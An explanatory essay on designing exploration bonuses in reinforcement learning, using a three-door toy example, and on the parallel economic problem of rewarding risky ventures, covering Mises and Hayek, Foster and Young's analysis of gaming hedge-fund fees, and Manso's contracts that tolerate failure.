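# Rewarding exploration in reinforcement learning without knowing in advance which exploration is good

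## What an exploration bonus is and what its designer does not know

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher later. Nobody shows it the correct move. An agent can settle early on something that scores a little and never find anything better, so designers often add an exploration bonus, a reward on top of the task's own that makes the agent try what it would otherwise leave untried. The idea goes back to the early 1990s. An agent needs to explore exactly where nobody yet knows what will score well, so the designer has to set the bonus without knowing which exploration will prove valuable.

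### Reward, return and value

Most of the theory uses a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The task reward is the reward for what the designer wants done, such as scoring points in a game or delivering a parcel to the right address. Much of the literature calls it extrinsic reward.

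*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent's goal as finding a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all later rewards, usually discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Reward and value can differ, since a room that gives no reward can have a high value if it leads to a prize.

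The agent has to estimate these values from data it gathers itself, so it must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action with the best estimate so far, and exploring, which means taking another action to find out whether the estimates are wrong. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two options in which pure exploitation fails. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. A greedy agent tries each option once and then always takes the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better option gives 0 on its single trial, and the agent never tries it again because its average stays at 0.

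The usual measure of such a failure is regret, the reward lost over a period of learning compared with the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy in use. The unlucky greedy agent loses 1/4 per round, or about 250 over a thousand rounds, and its regret keeps growing at that rate indefinitely. A sound learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero. Since the loss depends on the environment, theorists either take the worst case over a set of environments or, as in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), average over environments according to a prior, the probabilities assigned to possible environments before any experience. Analysts can use regret to evaluate an agent, but it cannot serve as the agent's reward, because computing it requires already knowing the best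 policy.

A crude remedy is enough for the two-option problem. The agent takes the greedy option most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks an option at random. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that with a suitable ε, the regret over T rounds grows only as T to the power 2/3, up to a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The designer needs to know almost nothing about the options. The method works because a single random act fully tests an option, which is no longer true when a payoff requires a long run of correct acts.

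### The bonus and its weight

A bonus changes what the agent tries to maximise. In the form that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and many other papers use, at every step

total reward = task reward + β × bonus.

The bonus is typically an intrinsic reward, which the designer's program computes from the agent's experience, such as novelty or prediction error, rather than from success at the task. One well-known version counts how often the agent has seen an observation and gives a reward of one divided by the square root of that count, so the reward is 1 the first time, 1/2 the fourth, and 1/10 the hundredth. Another gives a larger reward when a model makes a larger error in predicting what the agent will see next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) separates global bonuses, which measure novelty against everything the agent has ever seen,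 from episodic ones, which reset at each attempt.

The weight β sets how much the bonus counts relative to the task reward. If the bonus is 1 for each new room and β is 0.1, ten new rooms add as much to the agent's total reward as one unit of task reward. At β = 0 the bonus has no effect, and at a very large β it drowns out the task reward. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers usually fix β in advance and tune it by hand, although it can strongly affect learning and the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states. Some designers let β decay over time because, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, so a bonus that persists may pull the trained policy away from the best one.

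### What a designer may know

"Knowing which exploration is good" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement in the subject is about which of them a bonus requires.

If a designer knows which actions will earn reward, there is little left to explore, because she could write the policy down or reward the agent for each correct move. A designer who only partly knows can also try giving extra rewards for what look like steps in the right direction. Ladosz, Weng and colleagues (2022) warn in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the result depends heavily on the designer's experience. An agent that receives too many penalties may stop moving, and one that receives too many rewards may repeat the same action endlessly.

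A designer who doesn't know where the reward is may instead know which kinds of experience tend to be informative. She may believe that the agent learns more from places it has rarely visited than from familiar ones, or that it should attend more to a pattern it is getting better at predicting than to one it will never predict. These beliefs are about learning in general, so they could hold in both a maze and a chemistry laboratory.

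The designer may instead know only how success is scored. For example, a program can check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one without containing any information about how to reach it, and the person who set it up may have no idea either.

A designer who knew which actions lead to reward could easily write a good exploration bonus, but would have little need for one. The question is whether a designer without that knowledge can still write a good bonus, using either general knowledge of which actions are informative or only the scoring rule.

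### Three doors

A small example keeps the answers comparable. Each attempt starts in a hall with three doors, and the agent has many attempts.

Door A opens onto a corridor of ten rooms. In each room the agent has two choices, one always right and the other always wrong. A wrong choice sends the agent back to the hall and ends the attempt. The corridor ends in a prize of 1. An agent that enters and chooses at random in each room reaches the prize with probability (1/2)^10, or once in 1,024 attempts on average.

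Behind Door B, a screen shows a new pattern of random static at every step. The agent earns no task reward for watching it. Ladosz and colleagues call this difficulty the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty keeps pressing the remote control because each press brings a picture it has never seen.

Door C is a one-way hatch that gives a reward of 50 with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, a mean of 0.5 per try. It is the best option for an agent that has never reached the prize, but an agent that knows its way through the corridor does better with Door A, which then gives a reward of 1 every time.

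The hatch comes in two versions. In the mild one, failure ends that attempt and the agent starts again in the hall. In the severe one, failure ends the agent for good, while a win returns it to the hall as before. For an agent that already knows the corridor and has a thousand attempts left, one try at the mild hatch lowers its expected total by half a point. One try at the severe hatch lowers it from 1,000 to about 10.5, because 99 times out of 100 the agent loses all its remaining attempts. The severe hatch is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the reward it has lost.

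Door A is a standard device in the field, usually called a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a close relative called DeepSea with ten levels, which gives a random policy the same one in 1,024 chance per attempt.

Even this toy example shows why β is hard to set. Suppose the bonus is 1 for every picture the agent has not seen before, and an attempt lets the agent watch the screen for 200 steps. At β = 0.01, an attempt spent watching static earns 2, twice the prize. At β = 0.001, it earns 0.2, which is less than the prize. A designer who knows neither the size of the prize nor how long the agent can watch cannot tell how small β needs to be.

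### Why an agent without a bonus may learn nothing

An agent that sees only Door A receives zero reward for every choice, right or wrong, until it reaches the prize. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* notes the consequence for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. If the estimates all start at zero, they stay there until the agent first happens to perform the whole correct sequence. Until then, an agent that gets nine rooms deep learns no more than one that fails in the first.

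A computer can make a thousand attempts quickly, so an agent choosing at random can solve the ten-room corridor. But each additional room doubles the expected number of attempts, to about a million for twenty rooms and a billion for thirty. An agent that remembered which choices had failed and tried the others would need at most eleven attempts for ten rooms, since each failure reveals the right choice in one room. Amin and colleagues call this directed exploration, as opposed to undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone. A bonus for reaching new rooms is one way to make an agent explore in a directed way.

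The other doors make the problem worse. Suppose the agent picks its door at random, chooses at random inside Door A, and becomes greedy as soon as it receives a reward. In each attempt, the mild hatch gives a reward with probability 1/300 and the corridor with probability 1/3,072, so the first reward comes from the hatch about 91 per cent of the time. When that happens, the agent's average reward is above zero for the hatch and zero for the other two doors, so it chooses the hatch in every later attempt and earns half a point less per attempt than the best policy. If the hatch is severe, the agent lasts about three attempts.

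Researchers build the same lure into their test problems. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) uses a chain of states in which an agent can collect a reward of 0.1 by staying at the start. Staying looks like the best policy until the agent has reached the distant goal once. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses two combination locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1, and agents tend to find the smaller reward first.

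Language models, the programs behind text-writing assistants, also have the corridor problem. In one common form of training, the model produces several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and the training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If every answer scores zero, the training step has no answer to make more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this as an exploration bottleneck, in which a model that gives the target a probability near zero may never produce it and so never receive a signal to learn from.

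In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this bottleneck. They gave a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a list of the links in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. On networks with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never found a path, and four training methods, including some that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers, left its success rate at zero. All four worked on networks with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model was right about a fifth of the time. The model learned to solve the hard networks only when the researchers added networks with five branches of five nodes to the training data. Adding networks with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two, did not help.

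These results come from one model and one puzzle, and the cleverer methods may not fail with others. When the reward is always zero, though, plain outcome-based training has nothing to learn from. That follows from the arithmetic, so it should hold for larger models too. The designer did not have to supply the missing paths but did need to offer easier problems of a suitable shape, which takes knowledge of the task that the scoring rule does not contain.

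### Uncertainty that experience can remove

Most bonuses are meant to reward experience where the agent is uncertain, and the three doors involve two kinds of uncertainty. In the first room, the agent does not know which choice is right, but one try is enough to find out. This uncertainty is reducible, or epistemic. The agent also cannot predict the next pattern of static, even after seeing a million patterns. This uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. Door C has both kinds. Whether the next try wins is random, but the agent could slowly learn the odds of winning. Learning is slow because single payoffs vary so much that after 400 tries at the mild hatch, the agent's average is still typically off by about 0.25.

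The standard formula splits total uncertainty about an observation into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden facts of the environment were known. The second is the amount of information those facts carry about the observation, which researchers treat as the part that more data will remove.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this last step can fail. In his construction, all the data come from one place, where every label is a fair coin flip, while at a second place the label equals a hidden bit. A single observation at the second place reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first provides any information about it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where the data come from as well as on what is uncertain. Young writes about prediction from data sets, but the point matters at least as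 much for an agent that chooses its own experience. An agent that watches the static for years will not learn the first turn in the corridor. Nor can it learn the odds at the severe hatch by repeated trial, although they are learnable in principle, because it can observe nothing more after its first failure.

### The positions

An older argument in economics is that a planner who owns all capital and decides which managers receive it cannot tell initiative from gambling, and so cannot reward the right ventures. Other economists answer that a contract can pay for experiments and tolerate early failure without predicting which experiment will succeed. In reinforcement learning, one view is that the designer need only reward uncertainty, meaning whatever the agent has not yet tried often enough to judge, as confidence-bound bonuses do. A related view is that curiosity has a general definition,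 such as improvement in prediction, that works in any environment. Bayesians reply that the designer must supply a prior, which then determines the value of each piece of exploration. Others would try many rewards and keep those whose agents do best at the task. The least demanding position is that a bonus may reward useless exploration as long as it cannot change which policy is best. This position draws on the theory of policy invariance, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* applies to episodic bonuses.

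## The argument that a planner cannot tell initiative from gambling

The argument comes from a dispute of the 1920s and 1930s over whether a socialist economy could work. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, two Austrian economists, thought that a planner who owned all capital would allocate it badly as soon as conditions changed. Their better-known objection is that without markets for land, machines and materials there are no prices to calculate with. Their separate objection about risk would apply even to a planner who knew every cost, because nobody can know in advance what an untried venture will return.

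### Mises on the manager without property

Mises made the argument in a 1920 essay, published in English in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, von Mises and colleagues, 1935). He was answering socialists who argued that the directors of joint-stock companies run flourishing businesses without owning them, and so should work just as well for society as for shareholders. Mises replied that the directors behind the successful companies do have property at stake, and that nationalisation is meant to remove exactly these people. They own shares or hope to, they can profit by trading in them, and they can pass their influence on to their heirs.

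That leaves a manager who spends other people's capital, and Mises thought the planner could treat him in two ways, both bad. If the planner lets him decide alone, his errors may do heavy damage. If committees or government offices must approve his decisions, he loses his initiative, since committees seldom favour bold innovations. Giving him a share of the profits makes matters worse, because he collects part of any gain in money but, having no property, can bear only moral responsibility for a loss. The larger his share, the riskier it is to let him decide alone.

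In his later book *Socialism* (available online from the Mises Institute), Mises criticized younger socialists who proposed an artificial market in which managers of state firms would buy and sell as if they were entrepreneurs. He objected that daily buying and selling is easier than moving capital out of some businesses and into others. Under capitalism, the people who move capital risk their own money. If a socialist state sent capital wherever managers promised the highest return, the managers who were "less cautious and more optimistic" would get it, and the sceptical ones would get nothing. A capitalist who hears the same promises weighs them against the chance of loss. If he weighs them badly, he loses capital, and with it his say over where capital goes next.

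A planner cannot solve this problem by forbidding speculation and allowing enterprise. In the book's chapter on speculation, Mises argues that all economic activity is speculative when conditions change. A shoemaker who promises a pair of shoes within a week at a fixed price differs only in degree from a company that sinks a coal mine in the hope of selling the coal years later. Mises cares more about who feels the result. An owner who speculates is the first to feel a loss, and it is much larger relative to his means than to society's. The head of a socialist industry feels it only as one citizen among millions.

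Mises puts the argument most sharply in a chapter available from Econlib as *The Impracticability of Socialism*. He claims that any socialist organisation that lets a manager act without relying on his fellow citizens also exposes the manager's decisions to "all the risks of mere gambling". To support this, he tries to design one that avoids the problem. He divides the economy into sections and gives each section's manager a one-time stock of plant. Managers keep most or all of their profit, and what they squander is not replaced. They must also be free to choose their materials, workers and products, because they cannot fairly answer for goods they made under orders. Finally, they must be able to sell plant to other sections at the best price they can get, at which point Mises remarks that the system he has described is capitalism.

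### Hayek on judging past risks

In the closing essay of the 1935 volume, which he edited, Hayek assumes for the sake of argument that state firms compete with each other, and asks how the planner would choose the people who run them. The planner could not act like a bank, which has a claim to a definite sum, because the managers borrowing from him would own nothing and he would bear all the risk. He would have to choose between their promises, each a claim that a certain return will come with a certain probability, and Hayek saw no objective test of how large the risk was.

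Hayek questions whether a planner could instead rely on a manager's track record, since the planner would have to decide whether the risks the manager ran in the past were justified. Even the best entrepreneur sometimes loses heavily, for instance when somebody else's invention makes his plant obsolete. A planner who judges by results will tend to prefer a manager who never makes a loss because he never takes a risk. If managers also lose their positions when they make a loss, their fear of loss will outweigh the chance of even the greatest profit. Hayek imagines managers crowding into safe investments until the rate of interest falls almost to zero, with nobody trying new methods.

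The planner could approve each venture himself, but then the official who signs would be the person really responsible, and the difficulties of bureaucracy would return. Hayek thought the obstacles to competitive socialism were very serious and that nobody had shown how to overcome them, though he did not claim it was absolutely impossible.

Mises mostly feared that managers would be reckless, because he had in mind a rule that gave them a share of profits but not of losses, and so a reason to gamble. Hayek was mostly worried about timidity, since he was thinking of managers who would lose their posts after a failure and so had reason to attempt nothing.

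### The argument in steps

Neither author set the argument out formally, but it can take this form:

1. The planner does not know what the manager knows about a venture's prospects.
2. The planner sees only what managers promise beforehand and what their ventures return afterwards.
3. Returns do not separate good judgement from luck.
4. The manager does not bear the loss when a venture fails.
5. Therefore any rule for handing out capital and rewards either deters good risks or pays for bad ones.

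To test whether the conclusion follows, suppose that a venture needs 10 units of capital and then returns either 100 or nothing. A sound venture succeeds one time in five, so it returns 20 on average. A gamble succeeds one time in twenty, so it returns 5 on average, half the capital invested. Only the manager can tell the two apart.

If the manager receives a tenth of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss, he expects to gain 1.8 from the sound venture and 0.45 from the gamble, so he undertakes both, as in Mises's case. If the planner also dismisses him after a failure, and he dreads dismissal as much as a loss of 5, the sound venture is worth −2.2 to him and the gamble even less, so he undertakes neither, as in Hayek's case.

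A rule between these two would make the manager pay a tenth of every loss as well as receive a tenth of every profit. A failure would then cost him 1. He would expect to gain 1 from the sound venture and lose 0.5 on the gamble, so he would undertake only the sound one. The planner can write this rule without knowing the odds. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that the manager does not bear the loss. If the planner could collect losses as easily as he pays out profits, not knowing the odds would do little harm.

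Even a manager with no property can have a salary to lose. The planner could pay 1 to a manager who undertakes nothing, 10 to one who succeeds, and nothing to one who fails. The sound venture is then worth 2 to the manager and the gamble only 0.5, so he undertakes a sound venture if he has one and otherwise keeps his salary. The planner needs a rough idea of the odds, since a salary above 2 would deter the sound venture too, and must also pay managers who undertake nothing. Economists have since designed contracts that deliberately tolerate failure.

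### How far the premises hold

A planner plausibly cannot tell initiative from gambling, but neither can private investors. Mises himself describes shareholders as committing their capital to men whose future ability they can only guess at. Unlike the planner, they risk their own capital. There are also many of them, so if one investor turns down a venture, another may fund it, whereas the planner's refusal is final.

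The claim that the planner sees only promises and returns is too strong. He can read the plans, inspect the works, or pay for a small trial before a large one. Hayek would reply that the inspector then becomes the real entrepreneur, and that he does not own the capital either. But it usually takes less knowledge to recognise a reckless venture than to find a good one. An inspector who does not know where to dig for coal can still notice that a manager has bet the whole year's budget on a single borehole.

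Returns distinguish judgement from luck more reliably when a manager makes many decisions. Over a hundred independent ventures of the kind just described, a manager with sound judgement will have about twenty successes and a gambler about five, so a planner will seldom confuse them. The return on a single coal mine reveals very little about its manager's judgement. Hayek's doubts about track records therefore apply best to large, one-off decisions.

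Returns also don't measure what a manager learned by failing. Suppose a hundred managers each go once through the hatch behind Door C. On average, one comes back with the reward of 50. Another manager enters the corridor behind Door A for the first time, fails in the sixth room and comes back with nothing, though he now knows the right choice in six of the ten rooms. A planner who ranks managers by returns puts the lucky gambler first and cannot tell the explorer from the ninety-nine gamblers who also came back with nothing.

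Private ownership of capital does not guarantee that the people who make the decisions bear the losses. CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts, reports findings by Ben-David, Birru and Rossi on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated private investment pools. Managers' contracts typically gave them about 20 per cent of the profits, but they effectively received about 50 per cent. This is because a loss in one fund does not reduce the fee that an investor owes to another, and managers and investors often abandon a fund after a loss, before later gains can offset it. In 2008 hedge funds lost $147.1 billion in aggregate before fees, and investors still paid $4.4 billion in incentive fees. These figures show that Mises's contrast between the owner and the propertyless manager is between two ways of handling capital, both found under capitalism, though they do not show that any manager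 gambled. Mises half conceded that capitalism contains both when he noted that private firms had the same bad experience with employees who had little money of their own and received a percentage of the profits.

### Foster and Young's theorem

The most exact version of the argument also concerns hedge funds. Many funds disclose neither what they hold nor how they trade, so an investor, like Hayek's planner, sees only promises and returns. The usual fee is about 2 per cent of the fund each year plus 20 per cent of any return above a benchmark. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) asked whether a different fee could attract skilled managers and keep out unskilled ones.

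They write the fund's growth in year t as the growth of a benchmark, such as a government bond, multiplied by a factor xₜ. A factor of 1.1 means that the fund ended the year 10 per cent above the benchmark. A manager is unskilled if nothing he does can raise the expected value of this factor above 1. The skilled manager in the comparison is certain to deliver a factor above 1 every year.

An unskilled manager can copy the skilled manager's returns without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. Suppose he starts with $100 million and wants to show 10 per cent above the benchmark. He picks an event to which the market gives one chance in eleven, such as a sharp fall in share prices, and sells 110 options, each of which obliges the fund to pay $1 million only if the event happens. At a fair price, each option sells for one eleventh of $1 million, so the sale brings in $10 million. The fund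 now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer if the event happens, and he puts it all in the benchmark asset.

Ten times out of eleven the event does not happen, and the fund finishes the year 10 per cent ahead of the benchmark. One time in eleven the buyers take the whole $110 million and the fund collapses. The average outcome is 110 × 10/11, or $100 million, so the manager has added nothing. He can multiply the fund by any factor x in the same way, by selling options on an event with probability 1 − 1/x. The fund then survives the year with probability 1/x.

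If he repeats this every year, the probability that the fund is still standing after T years is

1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T), or 1/∏xₜ.

For a 10 per cent excess return in each of ten years, this probability is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 0.386. More than a third of the managers who try it will show that return in all ten years. If option buyers pay a little more than the fair price, as insurance buyers usually do, the manager can sell options that ruin him less often, so Foster and Young state the result as a lower bound. More frequent reports do not help investors. A manager who has to report every day can copy each day's small excess return with a probability very close to 1, and over ten years these probabilities multiply to the same 0.386.

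Foster and Young give the chance that the strategy goes unexposed for several targets:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes modest returns is therefore very hard to catch. The chance of survival falls below one in twenty only after 32 years of faking 10 per cent, or 102 years of faking 3 per cent. Suppose that one manager in ten is skilled and the rest use the strategy to fake 10 per cent. Of a hundred managers, the ten skilled ones and about 35 of the others will have spotless records after ten years, so an investor who picks among them finds a skilled one less than a quarter of the time.

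If an unskilled manager's expected factor can never exceed 1, the same fraction is also the highest probability with which he can succeed. If he could multiply a fund by 2.59, which is ten years' growth at 10 per cent, with a probability above 1/2.59, his expected growth would exceed the benchmark's, which is impossible by definition. A good record is therefore evidence of skill, and the evidence is stronger when the compounded return is higher. Mises and Hayek's claim that returns cannot separate judgement from luck is too strong in this setting, because returns do separate them, though slowly. An unskilled manager collects fees in the meantime. The abstract of the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), similarly states that some measures of performance are proof against manipulation but no system of performance-based pay is.

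### Why changing the fee does not help

The theorem's second half is that, under any fee that never goes below zero, the unskilled manager's expected fee is at least as large, relative to his fund's expected value, as that of the skilled manager he copies. He receives the skilled manager's fee with probability 1/x, and his fund's expected value is also smaller by the factor x, so the ratio stays the same. He earns less in dollars because his fund is worth less on average. For a $100 million fund with a benchmark return of 5 per cent and a faked excess of 10 per cent, Foster and Young put his expected fees over ten years at more than $40 million, a little over half of the skilled manager's.

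One of the usual reforms is to pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This has no effect, because the faked fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Another is to hold back the bonus until the end. With the same benchmark and a 2 per cent annual fee, a fund that survives ten years grows from $100 million to $352 million, and its manager then collects $43.3 million. The September 2008 draft calls this the bonus's expected value, but he receives it only if the fund survives. The expected value is about $16.7 million, which is still a large reward for no skill.

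Mises would have wanted the manager to put his own property at risk, but Foster and Young find that a stake in the fund does not deter an unskilled manager who cares only about his average gain. Selling options at a fair price leaves the expected value of his stake unchanged, and he can still win fees on everyone else's money. A manager who dislikes risk would hesitate, but he could open several funds under separate names, each betting on a different event, to keep his total earnings close to the average.

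A penalty for poor results also fails, because any penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers deters skilled ones too. To make the penalty enforceable, the manager must deposit money that he forfeits if the fund collapses. Suppose that the deposit is $10 million, the target is again 10 per cent for ten years, and the benchmark earns nothing. An unskilled manager has a 0.386 probability of keeping his deposit and earning the fee, and otherwise loses the deposit, so the deal attracts him only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. A skilled manager could make $15.9 million by investing the $10 million himself, so he also needs a fee above that amount.

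This step assumes that the skilled manager can earn his high return on his own money elsewhere, as he may be able to in a market. In the planned economy that Mises and Hayek discussed, a manager would have no private fund to go back to, so a penalty could in principle drive away unskilled managers and keep skilled ones. But he would have no savings to deposit except what the planner had paid him.

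Foster and Young distinguish the alignment problem, which is making a manager want what his investors want, from the separation problem, which is telling skilled managers from unskilled ones. The rule that charged a manager a tenth of every loss solved the alignment problem for a manager who could already tell a sound venture from a gamble. But it does nothing to keep out a manager who can't tell them apart, as long as he can bet at fair odds and earn a fee when he wins.

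### What the theorem assumes and what transparency would change

The theorem's main assumption is that pay depends only on returns. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* states in its abstract that no system of pay can separate skilled from unskilled managers solely by their past returns, and that postponed or recoverable bonuses will not stop manipulation unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

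The proof also requires a market in which anyone can sell a bet of almost any size and probability at a fair price. Modern financial markets come close to this. A factory manager in 1920 had no such market and would have had to hide a gamble inside a real decision about machines or stocks of cotton, so his gambles would have been clumsier and probably easier to see. The theorem shows what an unskilled manager could earn but does not establish how many managers cheat, and Foster and Young do not try to work out what happens when many managers compete. They cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that the returns of many share-based funds resemble those from selling insurance against a market fall, but add that this does not prove intent.

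Intent makes little difference to the investors. A swindler who knowingly sells options and an honest manager who believes he has outwitted the market take the same risks and lose the same money. The honest manager is closer to Mises's optimistic managers, who also believed their own promises.

Transparency directly challenges the assumption about pay. An investor who could read the fund's books would see 110 options outstanding and a reserve equal to the amount the fund might owe. He could then work out, without any skill at forecasting, that the fund has a one-in-eleven chance of losing everything this year. In a newspaper article, *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young (2007) propose that funds report how much they stand to lose in bad outcomes, or guarantee that losses will stay below a set level, as a carmaker offers a warranty. In *The Not-So-Real-McCoy*, written as the financial crisis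 closed many funds, Foster and Young (2008) called far greater transparency the only solution.

A skilled manager who reveals his method may lose it to imitators, since no patent protects it. Foster and Young compare the industry to a car market in which the engines are locked in black boxes, so buyers cannot tell a good car from one that runs beautifully for a while and then breaks down. They also warn that a clever manager can use derivatives, such as options, to get round most measures of risk. Managers who are required to give a single figure for risk may therefore just learn which risks it leaves out.

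Even complete openness would leave part of Hayek's problem unsolved. The investor can judge the option seller because a market quotes odds on the event. Nobody quotes odds on a coal mine or a new kind of engine, and a manager who discloses every detail can still honestly say he thinks the chances are better than others do. The books show what he has staked and how much he could lose, but not whether his estimate of the chances was reasonable. Judging that requires some of the knowledge that the planner was supposed to lack.

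## Contracts that pay for experiments and tolerate failure

The market socialists, who defended planning against Mises and Hayek in the 1930s, wanted state firms to compete under rules set by a planning board. They wrote mostly about prices and much less about risk. A better answer on risk came some seventy years later from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose actions the payer cannot see.

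### The market socialists on risk

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, argued that a central planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes Robert Heilbroner's summary, in which the board only watches its warehouses, lowering a price when stocks rise and raising it when they run down. This may work for goods already on sale, but the board has no stocks to watch for a machine that nobody has built.

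The British economist Evan Durbin proposed that managers calculate how much each movable resource adds to output in each use, and send it where it adds most. Jesús Huerta de Soto, a Spanish economist and firm opponent of socialism, objects in *Final Considerations* that this calculation depends on forecasts of what people will want and what they will pay. For an untried product these forecasts are guesses, and Durbin's rule does not settle how to reward a manager for guessing well.

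H. D. Dickinson came closest to the problem in *The Economics of Socialism* (1939). In his plan, each state firm would keep its own profit-and-loss account, and its manager's bonuses would depend on its results. He took a loss as a sign of failure, though he did not think a profit always showed success. To allow for risk, he would add an uncertainty surcharge to the cost of each product, based on how often its sales and price had changed. He also wanted bonuses for technical experiments.

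Treating every loss as a failure recreates the timid manager Hayek described. The surcharge works like an insurance premium, which an insurer can calculate because many similar houses have burned down. But a new product has no past sales from which to calculate a surcharge. Rallo Julián, Bagus and Alonso Neira (2022), in *Knightian Uncertainty in Capitalism and Socialism*, explain the American economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risks, such as house fires, and true uncertainty, where a case is too unusual to belong to any group with a known record.

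*Final Considerations* includes the economist Don Lavoie's reply to the idea of paying bonuses for experiments. He argued that a board that cannot tell "bold initiative from reckless gambling" cannot pay managers to do one and not the other. Dickinson had no answer to this. Huerta de Soto goes further and claims that a board cannot sensibly award bonuses for results at all, because a board that knew which results were good would not need entrepreneurs. That does not follow, because a board can recognize a good result without knowing how to achieve it.

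### Manso's model

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asked how a principal, such as the owners of a company, should pay a manager to try something new. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the manager can idle, use a known method or try a new one. Both methods take effort, while idling takes none. The principal sees only these outcomes and can never make the manager pay money back. Mises's planner was in much the same position, since his managers had no property to lose.

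The known method succeeds with probability p every time. The new one succeeds with a lower probability, q, on its first trial. A success is a sign that the new method is good, and raises its chance of succeeding again to r, which is higher than p. This is a bandit problem, in which each trial brings information as well as a payoff. By exploration, Manso means trying the new method first, keeping it after a success and going back to the known one after a failure. The expected number of successes is then

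q + qr + (1 − q)p,

compared with 2p for using the known method twice. Exploration can come out ahead even though q is lower than p, because the manager repeats the new method only if it has worked.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned the model into a game about prospecting for gold. Mountain 1 yields 100 nuggets half the time and has an effort cost of 0.25 for the manager. Mountain 2 has an effort cost of 0.75. With probability q it is rich and yields 100 nuggets on every visit; otherwise it yields nothing. If q is 0.35, two visits to Mountain 1 yield 100 nuggets on average. Exploring means trying Mountain 2 first, then staying if it is rich and switching to Mountain 1 if it is not. This yields an average of 35 nuggets on the first visit and 35 + 32.5 on the second, or 102.5 in total.

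If the principal pays the manager a tenth of all the gold, the manager will not explore. In the first period, he expects to earn 5 nuggets from Mountain 1 and only 3.5 from Mountain 2, so exploring lowers his expected pay by 1.5. In the second period, what he has learned raises his expected pay from 5 to 6.75, a gain of 1.75. The net gain of 0.25 does not cover the extra effort, which averages 0.675. The principal would have to offer 27 per cent of the gold to get him to explore.

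If the principal instead pays a tenth of the second period's gold and nothing for the first, the manager no longer loses 1.5 by exploring, and the gain of 1.75 easily covers his effort. Exploring is also better for him than staying at home in the first period and visiting Mountain 1 in the second. The principal expects to pay 6.75 nuggets for exploration, compared with more than 27 under the 27 per cent share.

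### When failure itself earns pay

Even this contract pays more than it has to. Manso derives the cheapest contract that makes exploration at least as attractive to the manager as any other plan. The table shows what his formulas give for the gold game and for a second case. In the second case, the known method succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs 0.25 in effort, while the new method costs 0.5 and has a 70 per cent chance of being perfect and a 30 per cent chance of being worthless.

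| Results in the two periods | Total pay, gold game | Total pay, 80 per cent case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 0 | 2.04 |
| Failure, success | 0.50 | 2.36 |
| Success, failure | 0 | 0 |
| Success, success | 6.38 | 3.26 |

Neither contract pays for an early success followed by failure. The known method is more likely to succeed at first, so rewarding early success would encourage the manager to use that method. In the 80 per cent case, a manager who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

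The principal rewards whichever result is better evidence of exploration. In the gold game, an explorer is 1.3 times as likely to fail early as a manager who stays on Mountain 1 (65 per cent against 50), but 1.4 times as likely to succeed twice (35 against 25). The extra pay therefore goes to two successes. In the other case, an explorer is 1.5 times as likely to fail early (30 per cent against 20) and only 1.09 times as likely to succeed twice (70 against 64), so the principal rewards early failure. But an idle manager always fails and would collect that reward too, so the principal must also pay enough for two successes to make honest effort at least as attractive as idling.

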